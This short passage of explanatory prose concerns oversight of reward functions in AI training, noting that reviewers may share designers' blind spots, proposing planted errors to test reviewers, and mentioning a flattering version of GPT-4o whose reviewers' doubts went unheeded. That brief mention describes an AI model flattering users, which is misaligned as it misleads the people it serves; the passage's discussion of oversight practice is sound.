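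Reviewers may also share the designers' blind spots. The people who wrote wrong reward functions in Booth and colleagues' experiment might well have approved one another's. A firm could test its reviewers cheaply by planting known errors in some reward functions and counting how many they find. It would also have to act on its reviewers' doubts, which OpenAI did not do with the flattering version of GPT-4o.
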